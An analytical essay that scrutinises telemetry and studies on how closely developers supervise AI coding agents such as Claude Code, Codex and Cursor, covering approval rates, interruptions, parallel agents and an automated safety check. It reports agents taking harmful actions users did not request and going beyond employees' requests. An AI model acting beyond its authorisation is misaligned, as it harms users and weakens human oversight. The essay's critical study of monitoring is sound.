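Sarkar measures experience in years, so the wording of a prompt cannot make a user look more experienced. His result therefore gives some independent support to the idea that skilled developers get more out of agents. The support is limited because accepting an edit differs from starting a long run, and a developer with years of experience may still know little about the task.

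The acceptance rate is hard to interpret as a measure of supervision. Schulz notes that it depends on both how well the code matches what the user wanted and how readily the user applies generated code. He suggests that experienced developers may manage agents better, judge the code more confidently, or choose better-defined tasks. In each case they could accept more edits while checking them just as carefully, but they could also reach the same rate by checking less.

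In a sample of 1,000 users, about 61% of the requests that began a conversation asked the agent to implement something, and the others asked for explanations or plans. More experienced developers were more likely to plan before generating code, which suggests that they put more effort into the start of the job. LeadDev quotes Sarkar's suggestion that agents may shift the work from typing code to instructing and evaluating agents. This is close to the division Anthropic found, but the comparison is between developers with different amounts of experience, so it does not show anyone making that shift.

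To measure output, Sarkar used a stronger design, comparing organisations that already used Cursor before its agent existed with organisations that did not use Cursor during the study. After the agent became Cursor's default mode, merged pull requests rose by 39% in the first group relative to the trend in the second. Neither the size of merged pull requests nor the share that developers later reverted changed significantly.

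With 39% more pull requests of about the same size, total human time fell only if the average time spent on each one fell by more than 28%. Acceptances and merges don't show whether that happened, because neither measures the time people spent writing instructions or reading the agent's code.

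## Approvals, interruptions and running time in Claude Code

Merges and acceptance rates don't show what a developer does while the agent is working. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy covers part of this with Claude Code data on how long the agent runs before it stops, whether the user has to approve its actions, and how often the user steps in. Anthropic also analyzed nearly a million tool calls from its API. It concluded that experienced users approve fewer individual actions but seem to monitor the agent actively.

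Only some of these figures describe a change over time. The others compare different users or different tasks:

| Measure | First figure | Second figure | What the two figures compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9th-percentile turn | Under 25 minutes | Over 45 minutes | Late September 2025 and early January 2026 |
| Interventions per session by Anthropic's staff | 5.4 | 3.3 | August and December 2025 |
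| Sessions with full auto-approve | About 20% | Over 40% | Users with under 50 sessions and users with 750 |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% | Users with around 10 sessions and more experienced users |
| API tool calls with some human involvement | 87% | 67% | The simplest tasks and highly complex ones |

The auto-approve and interruption rates compare new users with experienced ones, so they can't show whether Claude Code's users as a whole supervised it less in January than in October.

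### How long the agent works before it stops

Half of all turns in Anthropic's data ended within about 45 seconds. This median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was similarly stable. But turns grew longer at the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one in a thousand exceeds.

From mid-January the 99.9th percentile declined somewhat. Anthropic suggests that the user base, which doubled between January and mid-February, had become more varied, and that people had returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. If the holidays affected the figure that much, they may also have raised the early January peak, although the increase had begun months earlier.

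Three other sets of logs provide a check on these figures. Baumann and colleagues timed turns in the Claude Code sessions in their public collection. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) analysed about 4,300 Claude Code and Codex sessions from the daily work of 43 developers, including their own. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines Claude Code telemetry and GitHub records from the client companies of Jellyfish, which analyses the work of engineering teams.

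| Data | Median | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all interactive Claude Code use | About 45 seconds | – | Over 45 minutes at the peak |
| Baumann and colleagues, public Claude Code sessions | About 20 seconds | – | 55 minutes |
| Zhu and colleagues, Claude Code and Codex | 38 seconds | 44 minutes | – |
| Jellyfish Research, client companies' Claude Code use | 1 minute | 27 minutes | 94 minutes |

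The four medians are more consistent than they appear. Jellyfish Research counts in whole minutes and adds one to the difference between a turn's first and last minute, so the shortest length it can record is one minute. Its median of one minute therefore shows only that at least half of the turns began and ended in the same counted minute, which is consistent with a true median of 20 or 45 seconds.

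The long turns differ much more. Among the developers that Zhu and colleagues studied, one request in a hundred took at least 44 minutes, while in Anthropic's data only about one turn in a thousand took that long. The two sources measure running time slightly differently, but the tenfold gap in frequency probably has more to do with the users and their work. A few people running long experiments could raise the 99.9th percentile for a whole product even if no one else changed how they work.

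A long turn can include a lot of waiting. TraceLab measures response time from the user's message to the agent's final response, including the time that tools take, according to its companion website, the SyFI Trace Atlas. Tools accounted for about 60% of total response time. Tool calls of more than a minute made up only 4% of calls but 85% of tool time, or roughly half of total response time. In some of these calls, the agent was waiting for a test or a program to finish. In others, it had passed work to a second agent or asked the user a question, which Claude Code also handles as a tool call. TraceLab's response times can therefore include the minutes a developer takes to answer, whereas Anthropic's clock stops when Claude asks a question.

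Jellyfish Research looked at a small sample of its longest runs and found one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process. Another only checked on something every ten minutes and produced no output. Both were among the most autonomous agents in the data when measured by running time.

In a typical exchange, the developer's pause lasts longer than the agent's work. In Zhu and colleagues' logs, the median wait for the next human message was 1.4 minutes, more than twice the agent's median running time per request. Developers may not have spent all of that wait on the task.

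### The "deployment overhang"

Anthropic argues that its findings point to a "significant deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people currently give them. Its main evidence is that the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose smoothly. If only the models' abilities limited turn length, new releases should have produced sudden jumps. The steady rise suggests that users were gradually learning to trust the agent with larger tasks, or that the product was improving.

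A smooth line is weak evidence for this. The chart shows a seven-day rolling average, and people don't all change models on release day, so a sudden jump would look more gradual. Even if growing trust caused the entire rise, that would not show that the earlier models could have done the larger tasks well.

Jellyfish Research's data, which separates two models, adds to the doubt. The 99.9th percentile for Claude Opus 4.6 stayed between about 70 and 100 minutes. For Opus 4.7 it started lower, jumped above 150 minutes as people began adopting the model, and settled near 90 minutes by late April 2026. Jellyfish takes this as a sign that new models extend how long agents can run. But 90 minutes is within the older model's range, so the lasting effect may be small, and the spike may have come from people trying the new model on unusually large jobs.

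Readers who discussed Anthropic's study on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, objected to its focus on such extreme turns. One commenter, louiereederson, asked whether the measure reflected the model's capability or just how extreme some users are, and found it suspicious that the lower percentiles showed no clear trend. Another commenter, bpodgursky, replied that most requests are quick questions or tiny fixes, which would not take longer even with a more capable agent.

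The reply is right about the median. An agent that answers a question in thirty seconds can't become more autonomous by taking two minutes, so a flat median doesn't show that delegation didn't change. But by the same reasoning, the 99.9th percentile depends on the few people with very large jobs, and Anthropic's user base was changing quickly. Louiereederson suggested reporting the percentiles separately for each cohort, such as everyone who signed up in the same month. If the longest turns also grew within each cohort, a change in the user base could not explain the increase so easily.

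Anthropic's other evidence comes from its own employees. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude judged both how difficult the tasks were and whether they had succeeded. Even taken at face value, these figures are weak evidence of unused capability, because they would be the same if the agent had improved and the employees had adjusted to it.

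Anthropic warns that turn lengths in Claude Code are not directly comparable with METR's estimates of how difficult a task AI models can complete. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate, while the 99.9th-percentile turn was about 42 minutes when Anthropic wrote its report. But METR's figure is the time a person would need, and the agent might finish the same task in twenty minutes, so a 42-minute turn could contain more than five hours' worth of human work. METR also tests models without human interaction or real consequences, whereas Claude Code users interrupt the agent and answer its questions.

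Despite this warning, Anthropic concludes that the two measurements together suggest people give models less freedom than the models can handle. The comparison can't support that conclusion, though it may be true. A better test would have similar developers give the agent similar tasks, some with frequent check-ins and some with few, and compare the finished code. If the code were just as good with fewer check-ins, that would be direct evidence that people could safely give the agent more autonomy than they do.

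### Whether experienced users watch more closely

More experienced users both auto-approve and interrupt Claude more often. Anthropic suggests that newcomers rarely need to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let Claude run and step in when something goes wrong. It takes the higher interruption rate as a sign of "some form of active monitoring".

The interruption rate could rise just as much if experienced users paid no more attention than newcomers but had longer turns. Suppose a user is equally likely to interrupt in any minute of the agent's work, and interrupts 5% of turns. If every turn becomes twice as long, the chance that a turn passes without an interruption falls from 95% to 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, so the user interrupts 9.75% of turns. Turns would need to be only about 84% longer to produce the 9% that Anthropic found.

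The stable median doesn't rule this out. It covers all users together, and a modest number of long turns can raise the interruption rate without affecting the median. For example, if a user interrupts 5% of two-minute turns, then at the same chance per minute they would interrupt about 68% of 45-minute turns. If 6% of their turns lasted 45 minutes and the rest lasted two, they would interrupt close to 9% of turns overall.

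Experienced users may well have longer turns, since they auto-approve more often and Anthropic suggests that power users' growing trust helps explain the longest turns. But the study's main text breaks down only auto-approval and interruptions by experience, not turn length, so readers can't calculate how often newcomers and veterans interrupt per minute of agent work, which would bear on how closely they watch the agent.

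Interruptions may also replace refusals of permission. A developer who dislikes a command can refuse permission in Manual mode, but has to interrupt when auto-approve is on. Suppose each turn contains three permission prompts and the user refuses 3% of them. The user would then refuse something in about 9% of turns, and those refusals might not count as interruptions. Newcomers might then already be objecting to the agent's actions as often as veterans, or more often, and the rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% would show only a change in how users object.

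The main text also doesn't give the interruption rate for auto-approved sessions alone. At 750 sessions, users still ran more than half of their sessions without full auto-approve, so the extra interruptions could have come mostly from sessions where they were approving actions anyway.

The experienced users also used Claude Code unusually often. The comparison covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study appeared on February 18, 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, weekends included. Their later sessions also used newer models and newer versions of Claude Code. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which require more human input, and it found that interruptions increase with task complexity.

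The reasons for interruptions give its interpretation partial support. Anthropic had Claude read 500,000 interruptions and group them by cause:

| Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing or committing | 7% |
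| To change the requirements | 5% |

The largest group of interruptions, corrections partway through a task, looks like real monitoring because a developer has to notice what the agent is doing to correct it. But a developer can interrupt a hanging agent after noticing only that it hasn't finished, and longer turns create more opportunities for that. If Anthropic published the reasons for interruptions separately for new and experienced users, readers could see whether the additional interruptions were corrections or impatience.

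In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers reported that they kept monitoring agents after delegating a task and intervened mainly when the agent departed from the task's intent, scope or direction. Smaller shares had intervened because the agent was about to change files it shouldn't touch (35%) or run a risky command (34%). One commenter on Anthropic's study, arjie, described running Claude Code with permission checks off most of the time but often switching back to see what it was doing. This is what Anthropic means by active monitoring, but telemetry would not record it unless he then typed something.

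Some experienced users certainly monitor the agent while it runs. But the interruption rate can't show that they monitor it more closely than newcomers do, or that their monitoring makes up for the approvals they no longer give.

### When the agent stops to ask

When an agent asks a question, its user can make a decision without having to watch it work. Anthropic compared how often Claude stopped to ask for clarification with how often users interrupted it in 500,000 interactive sessions. Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Interruptions also increased with complexity, but more slowly, and on complex tasks Claude asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it.

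The user did not have a meaningful decision to make at every one of these stops. In 35% of them Claude offered a choice between approaches, and in 13% it asked about a vague or incomplete request. But 21% were to gather test results or other diagnostic information, and 12% were to request passwords or access. If developers gave Claude permission to run the tests and a login for the test server, it could skip many of those questions without any loss of human judgment. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that features such as plan mode may affect how often it stops.

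Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted the agent more often than it asked for clarification in public Claude Code sessions, the opposite of what Anthropic found. The agent asked for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, depending on how much of the committed code it had written, while users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2%. Baumann and colleagues were surprised that the share of agent stops was so far below Anthropic's. The two studies may count questions differently, and the public sessions come mostly from later versions of Claude Code and from a much smaller group of open-source developers. It is therefore unclear whether Claude usually stops itself more often than users stop it, even in Claude Code alone.

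In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 65% of surveyed developers wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Developers who had intervened because an agent misunderstood the task were more likely to want a pause for ambiguity. The total number of questions an agent asks is weak evidence of whether it stops at these points.

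### Human involvement in the API data

Claude Code is one product, so Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls from its API, where thousands of customers run their own agents. Anthropic used Claude to estimate, from the context of each call, how much oversight it had and whether its action could be undone. By these estimates, 73% of calls had a human in the loop in some way, 80% had at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a need for human approval, and only 0.8% of actions were irreversible.

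Anthropic treats the estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. Its researchers checked the labels and found that Claude was nearly always right when it said no human was involved, but that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. For instance, an agent that screens customers' messages handles text written by people, but none of them directs it. The true share of calls with a human in the loop is therefore probably below 73%.

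That upper bound covers only human involvement visible in the context of the call, not any later review in the customer's own system. Long agent runs also count for more than short ones, as in the Economic Index's API data, and only about half of the calls were for software engineering. The 73% therefore can't be read as the share of coding tasks that a person supervises.

Humans were involved in 67% of calls in complex tasks, compared with 87% in the simplest. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many, and that experienced users may account for a disproportionate share of complex tasks. Some of the difference also comes from counting individual actions, because after a user approves a plan once, a large fix produces more calls than a small one.

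### Jellyfish's measure of supervision

A Jellyfish Research study seems at first to show more directly that supervision declines as agents run longer. It defines supervision as the percentage of a turn's time in which a human is actively involved, and calls it low at 30% or less. Supervision was low in 9% of turns below the 90th percentile of length but in 83% of the longest 0.1%.

Much of this difference comes from how a turn is defined. A turn runs from one human input to the next, so the longest turns are the ones in which nobody typed anything for a long time. If a developer sends a correction forty minutes into a ninety-minute run, the telemetry records two shorter turns, so supervising the run removes it from the longest group.

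The percentage also falls as turns get longer, even if the developer does exactly the same work each time. Suppose she spends one minute on the request:

| Human time | Agent time | Human share of the total | Jellyfish's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 minute | 50% | Medium |
| 1 minute | 3 minutes | 25% | Low |
| 1 minute | 94 minutes | 1% | Low |

The 17% of the longest turns that did not count as low in human involvement are harder to explain. For a 94-minute turn to have more than 30% human involvement, someone would have to be active for over 28 minutes of a period that supposedly contains no human input. Jellyfish combines turns into sessions when it analyzes supervision, which may explain the extra human time, but it doesn't give the exact calculation.

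The telemetry also counts a developer as involved only when she types, so a turn counts as barely supervised even if she reads along for an hour and a half. Jellyfish acknowledges that it cannot distinguish an interruption from a message that only adds context. A developer can send such a message without stopping the agent, which, according to Zhu and colleagues, then receives it with the result of its next tool call.

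The Jellyfish data does show that turns in which nobody types can produce a lot of code. Long turns with low supervision added about 11,800 net lines on average, compared with about 1,000 for long turns with high supervision. The longest 0.1% of turns also led to more merged pull requests, though still fewer than one for every five turns (0.178 per turn, against 0.016 for turns below the 90th percentile of length). The telemetry doesn't show how carefully anyone read the code before merging it.

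### What an approval is worth

Anthropic has published two figures for how often users approve permission prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the automatic check that can replace the prompts, puts the rate at 93%. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts it at 97%. If both figures were measured the same way, the refusal rate fell by more than half, from 7% to 3%, but Anthropic doesn't say whether they were.

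Anthropic takes the 97% acceptance rate as a sign that many users approve prompts without reading them. The rate alone can't establish that, because most commands are safe and a careful reviewer would approve them too. It also covers only actions that trigger a prompt, which reading and searching files never do.

An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to use the agent in a test environment. During each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after fifty or more prompts. The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

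The testers were not working on their own code, and developers might be more careful when a command could delete their work. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it used the experiment to justify changing the default. Still, the gap is very large, and the decline over a session fits with people getting used to pressing "Yes". A developer who stops giving approvals may therefore lose little real supervision.

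Switching from manual approval to the automatic check is less favourable for developers who read every command. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond an employee's request, the check missed 17%. Anthropic wrote then that the check was arguably a step backwards from careful manual approval.

Anthropic also reports data from real use, but only for sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 2.4% of sessions in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of sessions with manual approval. Anthropic doesn't report how often each mode led to a flag. If auto mode produced three times as many flagged sessions for the same amount of use, it would have led to more sessions with such an action overall, despite the lower percentage.

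Users seem to examine plans much more closely than requests for permission. Anthropic found that they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of permission requests. Some of those rejections are probably requests for a revision and not signs that the plan was bad, but a user still has to form some opinion of a plan before asking for a different one. This fits the earlier evidence that people concentrate on what the agent should do and leave most of the execution to it. A measure based only on approvals of single actions therefore misses the stage at which users object most often.

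Anthropic argued in February that requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The experiment with dangerous commands supports that argument better than the February data, because it tested whether people noticed a danger, not just how often they approved actions.

### Settings, defaults and broken trends

Many users had stopped seeing most permission prompts before Anthropic changed the default. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start in the mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules were very broad. Some allowed any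 command, and many others allowed any Python or JavaScript program, which is nearly as broad because those programs can run other commands.

A session with one of these rules may contain hardly any approval prompts, even if the user never turned on full auto-approve. The February figures of 20% and 40% could therefore understate how many sessions ran without much approval. They also can't be compared directly with the 25% from August, because they describe users at particular levels of experience, while the August figure covers all interactive sessions.

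Product settings can change how many approvals a developer gives without changing how closely she follows the work. One such setting is sandboxing, which confines the agent to an area where it can do limited damage and lets it act there without asking. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that sandboxing cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%.

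The defaults also affected the February comparison between newcomers and veterans. At that time Claude Code asked for approval of each file change and shell command unless the user chose otherwise. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* noted when auto mode arrived in March that this design limited unattended work. Because of the default, new users started out approving actions whether or not they wanted to, and some hadn't yet found the setting to change it. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the rise in auto-approval may come from people adjusting the product to preferences they already had. If so, that part of the rise doesn't show that experience made them trust the agent more.

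According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, auto mode began as a research preview for Team plans, and administrators had to enable it. It became the default on August 14, except for users who had already set a different one. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. New users now start without the routine prompts that new users had to answer in February, so a repeat of the study could find little difference in approvals between new and experienced users, even if experienced users still trusted the agent more.

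Anthropic's announcement gives scattered evidence about the use of auto mode, but not the share of all sessions that run in it. Simon Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic staff in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* as saying that almost everyone at the company uses it. At Gusto, an Anthropic customer, the automatic check blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions after mid-May. Among Team and Enterprise customers who had adopted auto mode, its users produced about 25% more pull requests, but developers who produce a lot of code may also be the most eager to stop answering prompts.

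In auto mode, Claude Code returns to manual approvals if the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session. These approvals differ from routine ones without auto mode because the user sees them only after the agent has repeatedly tried actions the check classified as risky. A fall in total approvals could therefore mean that users review the remaining ones more carefully, or that they give less attention to everything else.

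Enterprise customers kept manual approval as their default for longer than Team customers, which could help Anthropic separate the effect of the default from changes in the users themselves. Anthropic could compare the two groups just before and just after August 14 on interruptions per minute, rejected plans and the share of the agent's code that developers later undid. The two groups differ in other ways, but a sudden change among Team customers alone would suggest that the default caused it, rather than a gradual growth of trust.

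## Task size, parallel agents and automatic commits in Codex and Cursor

Anthropic's telemetry mostly follows one agent through one turn. OpenAI and Cursor publish figures on how large a job people request, how many agents they run at once, and how much of the agents' code enters a project without a developer clicking to accept it. These figures show a good deal of delegation, especially among heavy users, but they include much less information about supervision.

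### The people in the Codex data

OpenAI's June 2026 paper on Codex covers three groups: people on personal plans ("individual users"), people on Business and Enterprise plans ("organisational users"), and OpenAI's own staff. The staff have no usage limits, and OpenAI ran training sessions to spread Codex through its departments. Johnston and colleagues use the staff data to show what use may look like once most obstacles are gone, but they warn that the staff are not typical. All six authors worked for OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors.

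Codex began as a programming tool, but many of its users are not programmers. OpenAI used a model to label users by the kind of request they sent most often, and the developer labels covered about 59% of individual Codex users and 68% of organisational ones. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), a summary of the paper, the number of individual users outside software development had grown 137-fold since August 2025. This change in the mix of users could have a large effect on average usage figures.

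Not every exchange with Codex involves agentic work. In the week before June 11, about 40% of Codex turns used no external tool.

Each measure in the paper covers different people and dates:

| Measure | Users | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Task size | 0.1% sample of individual users who let OpenAI train on their data | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Agents in parallel | All three populations | Week before June 11, 2026 |
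| Daily running time | All three populations, interactive use only | April to June 2026 |

The task-size trend therefore leaves out everyone who uses Codex through an employer's account.

### Larger requests

To estimate task size, Johnston and colleagues gave sampled conversations to gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and asked how many minutes of active work an experienced person without AI would need to do what the user requested. They told the model to leave out waiting, approvals, builds and the agent's own running time.

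The share of active users in the sample who made at least one request worth over eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. Over the same period, the share who made at least one request worth over an hour rose from 35.4% to 70.2%. The data for February and March are incomplete, so the trend between December and May is less certain than the figures for those two months.

In the online shop, fixing the double discount might count as an hour's work, while rebuilding the whole checkout could easily exceed eight hours. A developer who asks for the rebuild delegates far more, but the estimate covers only what she asked for, not what Codex delivered or how long she spent testing it.

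The researchers checked the model's estimates against 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. The estimates correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers and at 0.69 with the site's difficulty score. So the model can tell easy problems from hard ones, at least among self-contained puzzles. The check doesn't show whether it can judge if a vague request about a large codebase would take six hours or ten.

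A correlation also doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low overall. If the model doubled every estimate, the correlation would stay the same, but many five-hour requests would be counted as longer than eight hours. The model tended to predict longer times than the fastest solvers needed, which the researchers attribute partly to those solvers' skill. OpenAI describes the thresholds as "directional rather than exact". A constant error of this kind would affect both December and May, so it casts more doubt on the 25.6% figure than on the rise in the share.

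An error that grew over time would be more serious. According to OpenAI's summary, the classifier had access to Codex transcripts, which can contain the agent's work as well as the user's request. If newer versions of Codex do more in response to the same request, such as adding tests and documentation, the classifier might rate that request as larger. OpenAI could rule this out by running the classifier again on the users' messages alone.

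In May 2026, the first turn of a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to request work that would take a person over an hour. Johnston and colleagues suggest that users start with the broadest request and then ask for narrower refinements. If so, many people who delegate a large job come back to adjust the result, as users did when they corrected their agents in the public sessions collected by Baumann and colleagues. However, only some conversations reach a fourth turn, and those may have started differently from the rest.

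A short request can also rely on instructions that someone wrote earlier. Codex users can save instructions for a particular kind of task as a reusable "skill". The share of weekly users who used at least one skill rose from 5.4% on March 1 to 26.6% on June 11. If the shop's lead developer writes a skill that lists every check a pricing change must pass, her colleagues can delegate the next fix in one line and still require all of those checks. The 26.6% includes skills that come with Codex, such as image generation, so it overstates how many users rely on instructions from their own team.

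### What "at least one request" can hide

The share of users who make at least one large request in a month rises when people make more requests, even if each request is no more likely to be large. If each request has a 0.5% chance of being worth over eight hours, about 9.5% of users who make 20 requests a month will make at least one that large (1 − 0.995^20). Among users who make 60, the share nearly triples to 26%.

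The same formula gives a rough idea of how much of OpenAI's increase extra activity could explain. Assume that everyone makes the same number of requests and that large ones stay equally rare:

| Estimated size of the request | Users with at least one, December 2025 | Users with at least one, May 2026 | Growth in requests per user that would explain the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 hour | 35.4% | 70.2% | 2.8-fold |
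| Over 8 hours | 2.1% | 25.6% | 14-fold |

No single increase in activity fits both rows. If requests per user had grown 2.8-fold, the eight-hour share would have reached only about 6%. Reaching 25.6% would also have required requests worth over eight hours to become about five times as common. These multipliers are rough because users differ widely in how much they use Codex. Johnston and colleagues also don't report the number of requests per user. Still, I doubt that more activity alone explains the rise in very large requests.

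A change in who uses Codex could explain more of the increase. People who can't program are unlikely to ask for a one-line code change, but they may well ask in a single sentence for a complete booking app, which could take an experienced developer days to build. As more of them joined, the share of users with a very large request could have risen even if no developer delegated more than before. OpenAI could test this by following the developers who already used Codex in December and reporting what share of their requests passed each threshold.

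### Several agents at once

Cursor's users have also moved from getting small pieces of help towards delegating whole tasks. In March 2025, Cursor had about 2.5 times as many users of Tab, its autocomplete feature, as users of its agent. By February 2026, it had twice as many agent users as Tab users, according to *The third era of AI software development* (Truell, 2026). Truell, Cursor's chief executive, adds that most users now never use Tab.

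Developers who switch from Tab to the agent are spared many small decisions, but the two ratios don't show how many developers switched. Cursor made the agent its default mode during this period, new customers may have started with it, and one person can use both features.

Some developers start another agent while one is still working. Johnston and colleagues counted Codex users as running agents in parallel if turns in different conversations overlapped by at least 30 seconds. Hollick, in *The asymmetry of token consumption*, counted Cursor users who opened a new agent chat while another agent was running. Hollick compares users grouped by how heavily they use Cursor. The p50 to p90 group contains users above the median but outside the top tenth, and the most engaged group appears to be the top 1%.

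| Users | Period | Ran at least two agents at once | Ran more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, individual | 1 week | 36.1% | – |
| Codex, organisational | 1 week | 32.6% | – |
| Codex, OpenAI staff | 1 week | 89.3% | 28.6% ran five or more |
| Cursor, p50 to p90 | 28 days | 25.2% | 3.1% ran three or more |
| Cursor, most engaged | 28 days | 86.6% | 40.4% ran three or more |

That week, 63.9% of individual Codex users, 67.4% of organisational users and 10.7% of staff never ran agents in parallel. The shares who ran at least two agents at once are 100% minus these figures. Most of the individual and organisational users who ran agents in parallel never had more than two running at a time.

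Like the task-size figures, all of these shares count people who did something at least once. A Codex user whose agents overlapped once for 31 seconds counts the same as someone who ran two agents all week. Over four weeks, even a rare habit produces a high share. If everyone in Cursor's p50 to p90 band had a 1% chance of running two agents on any given day, about 25% would do so at least once in 28 days. A daily chance of 7% would produce the most engaged group's 87%. Some of those users surely run several agents every day, but the figure doesn't show that the group normally works this way.

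In a related comparison, Cursor grouped people by their use of tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. If it grouped them the same way here, the gap between the groups is partly circular. A person who runs three agents at once uses more tokens than she would with one, so working in parallel makes her more likely to land in the top group.

In that comparison, 81% of power users used subagents on June 29, 2026, against 15% of users in the median band. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to handle part of a job. Several agents can work in one chat while the developer follows only the main one, so the number of agents is a poor measure of how many things the developer has to keep track of.

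Parallel work can be rare among users and still make up much of what agents do, because a small share of users accounts for most of the use. Hollick found that the top 10% of Cursor users consumed nearly two thirds of all tokens over four weeks. Codex use is similarly uneven. On average, engineers in organisational accounts produced 26.8% of their output tokens with Codex and the rest with ChatGPT, but Codex generated 88.3% of all the tokens those engineers produced. The average is lower because it counts each engineer equally, and many never used Codex.

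Johnston and colleagues write that many of OpenAI's staff oversee several agents, while outside users still do most of the work directly. The overlap data can't support that description of outside users, because a developer who never runs more than one agent at a time may still leave all the coding to it.

### Attention per agent

Running agents in parallel limits how closely a person can watch each one. On June 11, 2026, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex had turns running for 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, employees had recently averaged about 71 hours a day, which is possible because Johnston and colleagues add together the time of agents that run simultaneously. That 99th-percentile figure had grown by nearly 88% since April 7. Outside OpenAI, it grew by about 25% among organisational users and 50% among individual users, from much lower levels.

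Seventy-one hours is about three agents running around the clock, or seven running through a ten-hour working day. Someone who spent all ten hours watching the agents could give each hour of agent work only about eight and a half minutes on average. The median employee could have watched all 2.5 hours if the agents ran one after another.

Some of the 71 hours may be time agents spent waiting for a person. The researchers removed gaps of more than 30 minutes, most of which they attribute to Codex waiting for the user, but a 20-minute wait can still count as running time. A developer who responds slowly because she has too many agents could therefore appear to have agents that work longer on their own. The daily totals also can't be compared with the turn lengths from Claude Code, which measure one agent's time between two stops.

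Developers can watch their agents less and still check the results carefully. Suppose the developer at the online shop starts four agents at once, and each runs for 12 minutes. She can watch each for three minutes on average and then spend half an hour reviewing each result. She then supervises more carefully than a colleague who runs one agent for 12 minutes, reads the news in the meantime and merges the code unread. If she used to spend such waits on her phone, starting more agents may not even have reduced the attention she gave the first one.

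But she may run short of time afterwards. Four agents can return four sets of changes at once, and it is hard to keep spending two hours reading for 12 minutes of agent time. Truell argues that cloud agents make parallel work practical partly because they return logs, video recordings and live previews instead of diffs, so the developer can judge the result faster. This helps with some mistakes more than others. If a recording showed the shop refusing SAVE10 the second time, the fix would look successful, even if a customer could still get the discount again by typing save10. A developer who read the comparison in the code would be more likely to notice the mistake.

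To judge supervision, we therefore need to know how the time a person spends on each result changes as they run more agents, and neither company has published that. Their data don't show which agent a person was following or how long they spent on its output. The Codex paper describes the heaviest users as monitoring and reviewing several streams of work, which is plausible, but it measures only the agents' activity.

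Developers may also delegate some of the checking to agents. Code validation, a category in OpenAI's list of tasks that covers running tests and auditing code for security problems, is among the common uses of Codex in all three populations. A second agent that reviews the discount fix would count as more delegation and more parallel work. It might also catch the flaw that a hurried developer would miss.

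### Automatic acceptance in Cursor

The most widely repeated claim about falling supervision in Cursor comes from the company's Developer Habits Report, published in spring 2026. Gergely wrote in *The Pulse*, an issue of the software newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, that the share of Cursor's developers who let agents create commits without a manual step had risen from 10% to around 40% within a month. He described the 40% as developers "who no longer personally check the code".

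In Cursor's video *How are coding agents changing software engineering?*, an engineer at the company goes through the report and describes the figure differently, as the share of changes accepted without manual review, at about 36%. That makes it a percentage of changes, not of developers. Gergely's heading also refers to changes, but his text refers to people. Neither account defines a change, which could be an edited line, a file or everything the agent did in one turn. Cursor can't observe whether someone reads code, so "without manual review" most plausibly means that nobody pressed a button such as "Keep All".

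The share of changes accepted automatically can be very different from the share of developers who work that way. In the report, the median developer produces about 700 lines a week with Cursor, and the 90th percentile is closer to 9,000. A hypothetical group of 100 might have 90 developers who each produce 700 lines and ten who each produce 9,000. If six of those ten accept everything automatically and everyone else clicks to accept, 35% of all lines go in automatically, although only 6% of the developers work that way. If Cursor counts something like lines, a small group of heavy users could account for nearly the whole figure.

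Developers also don't have to click the button to use the agent's code. According to a reply to Akrm_Al-Hakimi in the Cursor forum thread *Cursor keeps forcing auto-accept when in agent mode*, the agent writes its edits straight into the developer's files. Cursor then highlights the edits and offers buttons to keep or undo them. A developer who ignores the buttons can still run, read and commit the new code.

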